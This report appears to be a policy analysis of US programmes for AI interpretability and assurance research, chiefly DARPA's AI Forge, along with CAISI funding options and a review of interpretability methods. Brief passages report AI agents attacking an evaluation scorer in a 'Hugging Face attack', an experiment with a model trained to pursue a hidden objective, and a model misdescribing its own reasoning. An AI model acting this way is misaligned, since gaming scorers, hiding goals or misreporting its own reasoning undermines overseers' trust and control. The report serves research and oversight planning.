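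| Step | ARPA-E | ARPA-H | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | October 2005 | April 2021 | July 2025 |
| First appropriation | Early 2009 | March 2022 | No separate one required to begin |
| Authorising law | August 2007 | December 2022 | None required |
| First permanent director | October 2009 | October 2022 | DARPA already had one |
| First call to researchers | April 2009 | March 2023 | June 2026 |
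| Months from proposal to first call | 42 | 23 | 11 |

The last column slightly overstates the speed of the existing agencies. NSF announced AI Forge with a report and a request for information, which asks researchers for ideas before any award is made. ARPA-E and ARPA-H offered money in their first calls and made their first awards about six and five months later, respectively.

Even so, the difference is large because an existing agency can skip several steps. A new agency needs an appropriation and eventually a statute that settles where it sits, how it may hire and what kinds of agreement it may sign. It then needs a director, whom the Senate must confirm at ARPA-E but not at ARPA-H. After that, it must recruit programme managers, contracting officers and lawyers before it can spend much. DARPA already has all of these, so a manager with an approved idea can use them immediately. Congress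 can also instruct an existing agency instead of creating a new one. For example, an amendment from Senator Brian Schatz would have given DARPA's director 90 days to identify fundamental research on AI reliability for defence (Congressional Record, 2025).

If a new AI assurance agency were proposed at the start of 2027, it would make its first awards in spring 2029 at the pace of ARPA-H, which had a president's backing, or in early 2031 at the pace of ARPA-E. Both estimates assume that Congress eventually agrees to create the agency, which it did not do for the National Technology Foundation.

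A separate agency with its own law is harder to close once it exists. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed abolishing ARPA-E, and Congress kept funding it. A DARPA programme ends after a few years by design, and a new director can end it sooner, which is a poor fit for research that may need a decade. At present, though, the delay in setting up a new agency matters more than permanence, because AI systems are changing much faster than Congress creates agencies. It therefore makes sense to start inside an existing agency and ask for a statute if the work proves useful. ARPA-H followed a version of this, with seven months between its creation and its law. The risk is that the second step never happens, which is probably the case if the programme is nearing its end and nobody has drafted a successor or found a permanent budget for its test facilities.

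### A larger CAISI

CAISI already tests advanced models, and think tanks have estimated the cost of expanding it more carefully than the cost of any other option. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes "CAISI+", which would stay in the Commerce Department and cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research on alignment, control and security. Its director would advise the president on AI risks and could warn the National Security Council directly.

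The centre would also need a highly secure computing facility. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who stole these could run the model. The facility could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced processors, but it would have to withstand attacks by foreign states. Under the memo's schedule, the centre would reach full capacity by early 2027, with a five-year authorisation and an outside review after three years. Congress did not provide money on that scale.

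In May 2026, Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis made a second estimate for the Institute for Progress, based on the staff, computing and contracts needed for each task that the Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given CAISI. They estimated that a limited centre would cost $26 million a year and one equipped for every task $84 million. CAISI had about $15 million at the time, a third of it from a temporary loan. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to the estimate for the limited centre, which Weinbaum and Tellis concluded would lack the staff to work with DARPA.

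Even the $84 million centre would be a poor substitute for an ARPA-style programme, because only about $7 million a year would go to contracts and grants. Weinbaum and Tellis set these at 10% of staff and overhead costs, and the rest would pay for the centre's own staff, computing and overheads. Fist and colleagues, also from the Institute for Progress, treat $84 million as a minimum. They want CAISI to post staff inside frontier AI companies and to sign contracts with those companies, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams.

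An enlarged CAISI would have access to models that university teams rarely get, and the experience to notice when a published method fails on a real system. But its research staff would probably be moved to testing whenever a company released a powerful model, and research projects that slipped after every major release would be a sign of this. CAISI would also lose some independence if it funded methods and then judged them, a conflict that TrojAI avoided by dividing these roles. Its permanence is uncertain too, although in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish an AI centre in law (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

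### Institutes and independent laboratories

The National Security Commission on AI also wanted Congress to fund 30 more of NSF's National AI Research Institutes, each a group of universities working on a shared subject. It estimated the cost at $600 million, appropriated over three years, which would run each institute for five years at about $4 million a year. NSF had the legal authority to do this, and a 2020 law lets other agencies contribute. Institutes train students, and five years is long enough for a group to follow an unexpected result.

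The institutes would have the same weaknesses as other university grants, and $4 million spread over several universities buys little computing power. CNAS would partly address the shortage by expanding the National AI Research Resource, an NSF pilot that gives researchers computing time, though it concedes that the pilot offers only a fraction of the computing power that leading companies have.

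An independent laboratory can hire engineers full-time and concentrate on one bottleneck. NSF's X-Labs initiative is for organisations that tackle problems university and company laboratories cannot easily solve. Fist and colleagues recommend using it for verification technology, tools that let rival countries or companies check how others are using AI chips. They reason that this work needs infrastructure too expensive for one university laboratory and has no clear commercial future. Much of interpretability fits this description too, so an X-Lab for interpretability seems a natural extension, though they do not propose one.

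The Tony Blair Institute proposed Sentinel, a British national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and act as the "brain" of a British and an international regulator (*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*). Combining research and regulation would keep regulators close to the science, but companies might share less with a laboratory that could use the information against them.

### Prizes

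With a prize, government sets a goal and pays whoever reaches it. The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 lets the heads of federal agencies hold such competitions, and private organisations can supply the money. In its advice on the Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) proposed prizes as part of an interpretability project "comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project". Defence and intelligence agencies would describe the kinds of explanation they need from AI systems. Prizes of different sizes would then reward progress on parts of the problem, such as finding the circuits in a network that produce a given behaviour, and government would commit to buying solutions that met its criteria. The proposal does not include a total budget.

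Prizes cost little if nobody succeeds, and they draw in people who would never apply for a federal contract. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, paid $4 million to the team whose system did best at finding and repairing flaws in software. But competitors usually pay their own costs until they win, and studying a large model is expensive. To get round this for verification technology, Fist and colleagues suggest selecting a few teams by their proposals and giving them a research budget and a small computing cluster. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use the clusters, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat.

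Prize competitions would suit adversarial robustness, where one team can attack what another has built and the result is clear. Interpretability is harder, because the field still has no agreed measure of success on which to award a prize. If an agency offered a large prize for the best explanation of a model, teams would compete to persuade the judges. The agency could instead hide a known fault in a model and pay teams to find it, although methods that find planted faults may not find those that arise by accident in training.

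## What the United States set up after the 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration put its research programme inside DARPA, with NSF and CAISI as partners, based on one sentence in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. DARPA took about ten months to set up the programme, called AI Forge. By late November 2026, nobody appears to have announced a funded project.

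### The text of the plan

The part of the Action Plan about speeding up innovation has a short section on interpretability, control and robustness. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the argument that specialists know in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. This makes it hard to predict what the model will do next, and hard to use it in defence or other work where lives are at stake. The White House concluded that the country could make fuller use of AI in national security if researchers solved these problems.

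This reasoning treats poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to using it. It does not mention harm to the public from systems already in use, which is a more common reason for funding safety research. On the day of the release, Breaking Defense remarked in *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* that unpredictable models are arguably hard to trust even when the stakes are lower.

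The White House made three recommendations in this section:

- DARPA should lead a "technology development program" on the three subjects, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.
- The government should give the same subjects priority in its next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal spending on AI research.
- The defence, energy and homeland security departments, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should coordinate hackathons, in which university researchers would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security weaknesses.

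The hackathons could find faults in existing systems within days, while a DARPA programme would look for new methods. Breaking Defense compared the hackathons to "Hack the Pentagon", a 2016 competition in which outsiders attacked Defense Department systems and reported the flaws. Priority in the strategic plan could keep the subjects on agencies' agendas after a DARPA programme ended. Only the first of the three recommendations puts a single agency in charge, so it is the one with the clearest responsibility.

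The plan is a policy statement. As Breaking Defense pointed out, it recommends actions and is not an executive order. It provides no funding, because only Congress can appropriate money. The sentence about DARPA sets no budget, deadline or measure of success, and does not specify who should do the research. DARPA and its partners had to decide all of this themselves and pay for the programme from money that Congress had already approved or might approve later.

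The public total for AI Forge is $40 million. It comes from an official release about an agreement between NSF and the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, does not state how many years the sum covers or each agency's share.

### From one sentence to a programme

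DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026 for eight companies that build frontier AI models and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies that want to use them. DARPA reports that the participants agreed on a list of research challenges, and that it also talked to the AI Action Plan's authors. It does not name the companies, and it lists no universities among the participants, although universities would do the research.

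The companies know which problems they are neglecting, so their advice can help DARPA avoid paying for work already under way. But they have little reason to suggest problems whose solutions would slow down their products. Independent researchers could have corrected for this, but DARPA did not consult universities until the list was finished. It then asked them what they could do and how they ranked the three fields, but not what the list had left out.

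On 1 June 2026 DARPA and NSF published the list of fifteen challenges, five in each field, and promised to revisit it every six months. The same day DARPA issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), with responses due by 22 June. It used the request mainly to build a register of universities willing to take part. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by its vice-president for research or someone of similar rank. DARPA would not review responses from individual academics.

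Many of the questions were about speed. DARPA asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard terms within 30 days of being chosen and, if not, which rules or terms had held it up. DARPA also asked about partnerships with defence contractors and whether the university could support classified work. The AI Forge projects themselves are fundamental research, a government category for work whose results researchers can ordinarily publish.

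Universities also had to agree that representatives of frontier AI companies could read their responses once the companies joined the programme, and that participants would share the intellectual property from any project, preferably under an open-source licence. Sharing intellectual property gives companies less reason to contribute than the commercial rights in Kraprayoon's proposal would, but an open-source licence would keep the results available to everyone.

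DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which it describes on its programme page as validating "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The number is weak evidence of such demand, because a response was only eight pages long and offered a route to later funding, so even a mildly interested university had good reason to send one. The forum's website lists 129 participating institutions, probably much the same group. That figure indicates how many universities might compete for money, but it is a poor measure of how much research is happening.

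DARPA and NSF share the programme, which Matthew Marge manages at DARPA. Erwin Gianchandani, NSF's assistant director for technology, innovation and partnerships, spoke for the programme at its launch, according to NSF. He heads the technology directorate that NSF set up in 2022.

Marge and Gianchandani's agencies work with universities through the AI Forge Forum, a standing body of universities, companies and government agencies. Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works for defence and intelligence agencies, administers the forum. GovSignals, a software company, runs its website. The Governing Council chooses the projects. The website lists thirteen government sponsors, of which only NSF and CAISI are outside defence and intelligence.

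### One funding cycle

Riverside Research expects to issue a call for projects about every six months. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the steps, which the first cycle's questions and answers fill in:

1. A university joins the forum.
2. Riverside Research posts the call to the forum's members and sends them a letter.
3. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, addressing one challenge. It attaches the researchers' CVs, a letter of endorsement, an estimate of the resources needed and a list of any existing inventions that the project would rely on.
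4. Riverside Research passes the abstracts to the Governing Council, which selects some of them for Pitch Day.
5. At Pitch Day, a lead researcher from each selected team presents the project, in person or online. Universities generally pay their own travel costs.
6. The council gives Riverside Research its final choices, and Riverside Research notifies the successful and unsuccessful teams.
7. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each chosen university.
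8. The team works for twelve months, then demonstrates its results to the council.

The limit of one abstract keeps the council's reading manageable, since its present members could send at most 129, but it leaves much of the choice to the universities. If one group at a university studies how AI agents fail during long tasks and another works on poisoned training data, administrators have to choose between them before any government reviewer sees either idea. They may prefer the more senior professor to the better proposal. If both groups submit anyway, the reviewers evaluate only the first complete abstract to arrive.

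The subcontract is also likely to cause delays. Riverside Research has to pass on certain government terms to every university it pays, including rules on protecting information. University lawyers often object to such terms if they restrict publication or the ownership of inventions. DARPA's question about 30 days suggests that it expected such delays. A university that needed three months to negotiate would hold up its own project, and the field could move on in the meantime.

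A professor who has to hire a postdoctoral researcher after signing the subcontract may lose three of the twelve months of work. Teams with staff already in place therefore have a large advantage, and they are more likely to propose something close to what they already do. Familiar work makes the results more reliable but goes against DARPA's stated wish for high-risk research.

Calls go out every six months and projects last twelve, so the council will probably choose its second group of projects, and perhaps its third, before it sees any results from the first.

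### What a standing forum gains

DARPA could have acted on the Action Plan's sentence through an ordinary solicitation, as it was already doing for related research. In February 2026 it launched CLARA, which *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes as an attempt to integrate machine learning with automated reasoning, software that reaches conclusions by logical proof. The office that runs AI Forge also issued an ordinary solicitation for a programme on decentralised AI, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence*.

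CLARA is built around one technical idea, which DARPA can test. AI Forge started with fifteen questions and no preferred method. A forum suits this broader set of questions better because managers can drop or add questions at the next call without designing a new programme. This is useful in a field where a method can become obsolete within a year.

DARPA already has another standing call, open until October 2027, for which applicants must also send an abstract and wait for an invitation before proposing a project. The forum adds a standing group of universities that have already agreed to the main conditions, and an administrator that negotiates with all of them, so DARPA's contracting officers can deal with one organisation instead of dozens. Unsuccessful teams can revise their ideas and try again, and a university can join without ever having held a federal contract.

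The largest potential gain is access to the frontier AI companies. Marge argued at the launch, in a statement DARPA published, that the companies have the models and computing power, while universities do deep research and train future researchers, so some important work is difficult for either to do alone. If the forum gives a university team regular use of the most capable models, it will provide something a grant of the same size could not buy.

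How much AI Forge helps research on models' internal workings depends on what kind of access the companies give. The first call offered cloud computing, and applicants had to estimate the computing time or model credits they needed. Credits for a commercial model usually let a researcher send it questions and read the answers. This is enough to study how an agent fails, or to attack it, but research on a model's internal workings requires the weights. The White House noted in the Action Plan that academic research often depends on access to weights and training data. Without special access, AI Forge teams working on internals would have to study openly released models, which they could do without a forum.

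It is also unclear which companies have joined. GovSignals' list of participants includes the thirteen government sponsors and the universities, but no companies. The eight companies at the workshop helped choose the questions, which is a much smaller commitment than sharing models or staff.

### What a standing forum loses

AI Forge gives teams less time than the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), through which the Defense Department funds basic science at universities. MURI's five-year awards average about $7.5 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. That is about $1.5 million a year, which was also the most a team could request for a year's work in AI Forge's first cycle. The longer award gives a MURI team time to train doctoral students from start to finish and recover from a failed first idea. But MURI chose only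 20 winners from 451 initial papers in 2026, so it could not easily take on AI Forge's subjects.

Unlike a phased DARPA programme, the published AI Forge cycle ends with the demonstration. To continue, a successful team would have to enter another competition, and its subject may no longer be on the list. Weak projects therefore end without anyone having to cancel them, but strong ones have no clear path to a usable tool. Frontier AI companies may not want to take over the research after one year, when most university projects have produced only a prototype and a paper.

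The forum's projects also lack a common test like the one NIST ran for TrojAI. AI Forge teams answer different questions and demonstrate their results to the council, which has to compare, for example, a tool for explaining an agent's plans with a defence against poisoned data. The council may therefore favour a good demonstration over a sound method.

The arrangement also makes the programme somewhat less visible to the public. DARPA ordinarily publishes the full call for anyone to read, but Riverside Research sends the AI Forge call to members of the forum. It pays universities through subcontracts, which are usually harder to trace in federal spending records than direct awards. Riverside's own costs may also reduce the money available for research.

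AI Forge uses the same one-year schedule for projects on the security of AI agents and on interpretability. That seems reasonable for agent security, where a team can build a defence, attack it and publish the code within a year. It suits the slower parts of interpretability less well, because researchers may need the first year just to find out whether their explanation of a model is correct.

### Progress by late November 2026

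Riverside Research probably issued the first cycle's call after the universities' responses arrived on 22 June, and the cycle had closed by 27 August, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. On 26 August the forum's website listed no active Project Ventures or published outcomes, as one would expect so soon after the deadline.

The second list of challenges was on the website by the same date, though GovSignals gives no publication date for the report behind it. DARPA had planned to leave six months between the lists, but the second appeared less than three months after the first. According to GovSignals, the new list has nine challenges, down from fifteen, and adds AI assurance to the three fields in the Action Plan. DARPA may have wanted the new list ready for the second call, or may have found fifteen questions too many for the money available. Either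 way, it revised the questions before any funded team had worked on them. Teams that were unsuccessful in the first cycle can try again only if their ideas fit the new list.

The forum then ran late. GovSignals told universities that the next schedule would appear on 23 October. On 25 November the website still listed that as a future date and showed no awards. DARPA's programme page also listed no awards on 24 October, and still described the forum as something the programme "will establish".

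The lack of announced awards does not mean the programme is in trouble. The council may have made its choices in October and Riverside Research could still be negotiating subcontracts, or projects may have started without an announcement. By late November, three months had passed since the first cycle closed, about half the time ARPA-E took from its first call to its first awards.

The missed schedule is a somewhat worse sign, because publishing a date requires no negotiation with a university. A neglected website could explain it, but the page uses the name CAISSI, so someone had edited it since the end of September, when CAISI was about to take that name. If no project had begun by 25 November, the first demonstration cannot take place before late November 2027, more than two years after the Action Plan.

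Several developments would show that the forum is stalling:

- **No named projects by the end of February 2027.** That would be six months after the first cycle closed.
- **New lists without new awards.** DARPA can revise its questions cheaply, so a third list would mean little if teams were still waiting for money to work on the first two.
- **Fewer abstracts from the same number of members.** A university loses nothing by staying on the list of 129, but writing a proposal takes its researchers' time. They will stop if they do not expect awards. Riverside Research knows how many abstracts it received, but does not appear to have published the number.
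- **Teams waiting for computing or models.** With only twelve months to work, a team that gets its credits in the fourth month has lost a quarter of its project, and will probably fall back on a smaller model.
- **Demonstrations without published results.** Project teams are supposed to release their work under a permissive open-source licence. If the website still shows no published outcomes several months after the first demonstrations, outside researchers will have no way to check or reuse what the public paid for.

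## Defining interpretability in a research plan

The White House did not define interpretability in the Action Plan, so DARPA defined it for AI Forge as the science of making "the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans". FAS uses the word more narrowly, for research that studies a model's internal processes, which it compares to an MRI scan. A university team could meet DARPA's definition without looking inside a model.

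Researchers use "interpretability" for three kinds of work. Suppose an online shop's AI assistant refuses a refund it should have paid. A *user explanation* gives the shop's owner a reason she can act on, such as that the assistant misread the date on the receipt. A *mechanistic account* identifies the parts of the model that processed the receipt and produced the refusal. A *failure attribution* uses only records and repeat runs to find what in the assistant's inputs or earlier steps led to the refusal.

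| Kind of work | Test of success | Who can do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| User explanation | People make better decisions with it than without it | Psychologists and interface designers, alongside machine-learning researchers | Real users and realistic tasks |
| Mechanistic account | Changing the mechanism changes the behaviour as predicted | Machine-learning researchers | The model's weights and computing power |
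| Failure attribution | Removing the alleged cause prevents the failure in repeat runs | Specialists in testing software and AI agents | Full records and a system they can rerun |

If a solicitation asks only for "interpretability", reviewers will receive proposals of all three kinds and have no common basis for ranking them. Each team will probably pass a test of its own choosing, and the agency will have trouble saying what the programme achieved.

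### User explanations and the Explainable AI programme

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA ran Explainable AI (XAI), a large programme on explanations for users. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a summary published by the Pentagon's testing office, describes its aim as producing more explainable models that kept a high level of accuracy. At the time, deep neural networks were the most accurate models but the hardest to understand, while simple models such as decision trees were easier to follow but less accurate. DARPA wanted to give developers a range of options between the two.

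In the presentation *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's first manager, Gunning (2017), listed questions a user would want to ask an AI system, including why it had not done something else, when it would fail and how to correct an error. The research teams tried three ways of answering them. Some changed neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Others built models with a more structured or causal design. A third group left the original model unchanged and experimented on it to build a simpler approximation of its behaviour.

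DARPA set two kinds of task: helping an analyst who receives recommendations from an AI system, and helping an operator who works with an autonomous system. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the developer teams built the models and the explanation interfaces, while another team studied the psychology of explanation. The final product was to be a library of software tools, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

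The programme tested its explanations on an unusually large number of people. In the 2021 presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Gunning's successor, Turek, counts about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example on a website that pays people for small tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

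Some results were practical. One technique checked whether an image classifier used the right part of a picture, and raised its accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Carnegie Mellon researchers, working with IARPA's TrojAI programme, built a tool for finding hidden triggers in classifiers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

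In one study, radiologists who saw explanations of a system that detects collapsed lungs could predict the system's answer better than they could identify the condition. Predicting the answer helps someone who is testing the system, but a doctor also needs to know when the answer is wrong.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a paper by one of the teams, describes a study in which people played a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper. The first version failed because the game was so complex that nobody could explain the helper's behaviour to a non-expert in an hour. In a simpler version, players defended a base with two groups of five soldiers and could hand one group to the AI. Explanations improved both their understanding of the helper and their scores. The players, who had 50 to 100 hours' experience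 of the game, began with what the team called "impressively wrong mental models" of how the AI worked, and part of the team's job was to get them to drop those assumptions.

Studies outside the programme give further reason for caution. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study in which explanations helped people no more than showing them the AI's confidence score. In *Are model explanations useful in practice* (AIhub, 2023), Carnegie Mellon researchers describe a study in which people did a simulated version of matching scientific papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw explanations found them helpful but made significantly worse decisions. A programme manager who measured satisfaction would have counted this tool as a success.

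A plan for user explanations needs at least two comparison groups, one with no help and one that sees only a confidence score, and should judge every group by its decisions. *Explainability in Focus*, a report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly on a 2025 seminar, still lists standardised metrics among the field's needs.

Large language models have made much of XAI's technology outdated. The programme mostly worked on explaining image classifiers and game-playing agents built for one task, and no company would now replace a frontier model with a decision tree to make it easier to understand. Language models can also explain themselves in plain English, which makes the interface easy to build, but their explanations may not be true. When researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model in 2025 how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. Inside the model,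 they found one pathway estimating the rough size of the answer and another working out its last digit. XAI's findings about people remain more useful than its tools, because users still have limited time and wrong assumptions.

### Accounts of mechanisms inside the model

A neural network represents whatever it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Causal interpretability is the attempt to find which patterns in those numbers produce a particular behaviour, and to prove it by changing them. A typical study has four steps:

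1. **Find a candidate.** Researchers record the activations for many texts and look for a pattern that appears with a particular concept. They often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into thousands or millions of such patterns, known as features.
2. **Make a prediction.** If a feature represents "Texas" and the model uses it to answer a question, then removing it should spoil the answer in a specific way.
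3. **Change the feature.** Researchers run the model again with the feature suppressed, strengthened or replaced, and leave everything else alone.
4. **Compare the results.** They check the new behaviour against the prediction. They should also make an equally large change to an unrelated feature, because almost any big disturbance will alter a model's output.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that appeared to connect Dallas to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This change is much stronger evidence that the Texas features affected the answer than their activity alone, since a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

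Researchers can also estimate how much of a behaviour a mechanism accounts for. One common measure is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where *m* is the model's score on a task. The three scores come from the whole model, the model with only the proposed mechanism working, and the model with all the relevant parts disabled. If the scores are 90%, 70% and 10%, then *F* is 60/80, or 75%. But the average can hide the cases that matter most. If a rare and dangerous failure runs through the other 25%, the account will miss it every time.

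Results published in 2025 leave a large part of models' behaviour unexplained. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and captured only part of the computation even for those. A simplified copy of a model, built from the features the researchers had found, predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. It took a person several hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words.

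Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a different problem in the same month. Sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. A method can produce features that look meaningful and still perform worse than a much simpler one, so a programme should require comparisons with simpler methods from the start.

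The most encouraging result came from an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so it is unclear from this exercise how much examining the model's internals helped them.

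These measurements are now more than eighteen months old, and newer methods may do better. But in June 2026 DARPA still asked AI Forge teams to turn "academic proofs-of-concept" in causal interpretability into tools that operators could rely on. The frontier AI companies at its January workshop, which know the state of the research better than anyone, had agreed to that list. A programme manager planning work on mechanisms could reasonably spend the first phase repeating the 2025 measurements on a current model, because setting a sensible target for improvement requires a recent baseline.

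Few universities can do this on the models that matter, and AI Forge may not change that. In the presentation *Frontier AI for National Security*, the programme's manager, Marge (2026), lists computing power and model credits among the things companies would contribute, but not model weights.

### Tracing failures from behaviour

Failure attribution needs much less access. Researchers change one thing in the system's surroundings, hold everything else constant and watch what happens. Druce's team used this approach on an agent trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge its opponents skilfully. The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on otherwise".

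Druce and colleagues could not get a sensible explanation out of the agent. After a long search for errors in their own software, they tested the agent by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already covered or moving the player to another place. Each time, the score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations. The researchers compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and has no idea what the character would do in a different scene.

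Behavioural tests can therefore show that an agent has no strategy to explain, which is useful to know. A user explanation would have been misleading here, because any reason given for a move would have implied a strategy the agent did not have.

Even when a system behaves consistently, researchers have to choose which cause of its behaviour to report. Druce and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody watered them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but only the gardener's omission is a useful explanation. Software that ranks possible causes cannot make this distinction unless someone supplies the necessary common-sense knowledge.

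Finding the cause of a failure takes a lot of computation when the task is long. If an AI agent fails after 300 steps, researchers could test each step by altering it and rerunning the task from that point, perhaps 20 times because agents do not behave identically every time. That takes 6,000 partial runs. If the failure needed a combination of two steps, there are 44,850 pairs to test, which takes nearly 900,000 runs. Teams have to narrow the search, and how well they do so is a good measure of their method.

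Complete records of the Hugging Face attack did not settle its cause, and OpenAI and METR still disagreed about the agents' motive. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Researchers could test this by repeating the evaluation in a fully simulated network and telling half the agents exactly how the scorer works. If METR is right, those agents should attack much less often than the others. Neither investigation had time for this kind of experiment, but a funded team might.

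### AI Forge's first five challenges

DARPA's June 2026 list covered all three kinds of work, and added a fifth problem that is not really any of them.

- **Scaling causal interpretability.** Operators should be able to learn which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. This is the most ambitious of the five, and the 2025 results suggest that a twelve-month project could manage only a small part of it.
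- **Black-box analysis of long-horizon failures.** Teams would trace a failure that appears only after many steps, without access to the model's internals, and keep verifiable records that let an operator assign responsibility.
- **Automated interpretability at scale.** Software would write explanations for different users and cover images, sound and other sensor data as well as text. DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much, so it wants continuous checking of the explanations. The unreliable agents that METR used on the Hugging Face transcripts illustrate the problem.
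- **Interpretability of AI agents.** Operators should be able to follow how an agent sets goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory. When a monitor notices odd behaviour, the tools should propose causes that someone can test, possibly including a particular stage of the model's training. That requires information which usually only the developer has.
- **Evaluation of AI systems for scientific discovery.** Teams would find ways to judge scientific results from systems that know more than the people checking them.

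DARPA calls its overall aim "operational interpretability". This requires each explanation to be usable by someone in a particular job. DARPA wants methods that suit specific roles, work at scale and prove useful on benchmarks drawn from real missions. These methods should help people understand a model's uncertainty, anticipate its failures and decide when to step in.

The same finding can pass this test for one person and fail it for another. An engineer repairing a model can use a list of 200 features that contributed to an error, but an operator with ten seconds to decide whether to stop a drone cannot. Turek similarly distinguished between developers, end users, and policymakers or regulators in a 2021 presentation. A challenge should therefore name the user, the decision and the time available, but DARPA's five challenges mostly leave these to the applicants. A demonstration in which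 only the researchers who built a tool operate it would be a sign of trouble.

DARPA does not fully explain why it put AI-made science under interpretability, but its guide gives some clues. The guide suggests that the tools of causal interpretability could also extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data, so that researchers could learn things the model has picked up that they don't know. Evaluators of AI-made science would also have to assess explanations and causal accounts, not only code and proofs. In both cases, people are trying to understand something a machine has produced that they cannot easily judge.

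Interpretability is still a poor fit for checking scientific results produced by AI. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the system found it, and understanding the system's internals completely would not make a false proof true. The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS workshop *AI for Science* treat the subject as a verification problem, because AI systems now generate scientific claims faster than people can check them. Interpretability specialists are also an odd choice for the work, which needs chemists, biologists and people who know how laboratories reproduce results.

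### The two challenges that replaced them

DARPA had apparently reached a similar view by late August. The second list on the GovSignals website places AI-made science under AI assurance. The two challenges left under interpretability, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", both address whether people can detect a failure early enough to act, establish its cause and correct it.

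The new list is organised by whether the operator needs help before or after a failure. It is closer to operational interpretability than the first list because each heading implies a decision. It also leaves the method open, so a team that studies activations can compete directly with one that studies only behaviour. This freedom resembles the Air Force's open competitions, but it makes a common test more important.

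Predicting failure matters most for agents, which can spend money or change records before anyone reads their output. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* makes this point in arguing for monitoring agents as they act. But a good predictor may explain nothing. For example, a rule that flags any run with three error messages in a row might work well without helping its author understand the agent. If DARPA wants interpretability from this challenge, it has to ask for the reason behind each warning and test whether that reason is correct.

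"Accountability" could also give the second challenge two different aims. A military investigator wants to know who or what was responsible for a failure, including the person who wrote the instructions. An engineer wants to know what to change so that the failure does not happen again. The same evidence may serve both, but the investigator needs only a credible account of one event, while the engineer needs a cause that holds across many.

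### What an operator needs from a warning

A manager might test a tool for predicting failure by having it monitor 1,000 runs of an AI agent. In this made-up example, the tool flags 40 runs as likely to fail and gives a reason for each. In total, 50 runs fail, including 30 of the 40 flagged.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 940 | 960 |
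| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of warnings that are correct, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of failures the tool catches, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Flagging more runs could raise recall but would usually lower precision.

Whether 75% and 60% are good enough depends on the costs. Suppose the runs are refund decisions, and each failure that gets through costs the shop $100. A member of staff can check a run for $5 and always spots a failure. Without the tool, the shop loses $5,000. With the tool, it spends $200 checking the flagged runs and loses $2,000 on the 20 failures the tool misses, for a total of $2,200. Checking all 1,000 runs would cost $5,000, so the tool is clearly worthwhile.

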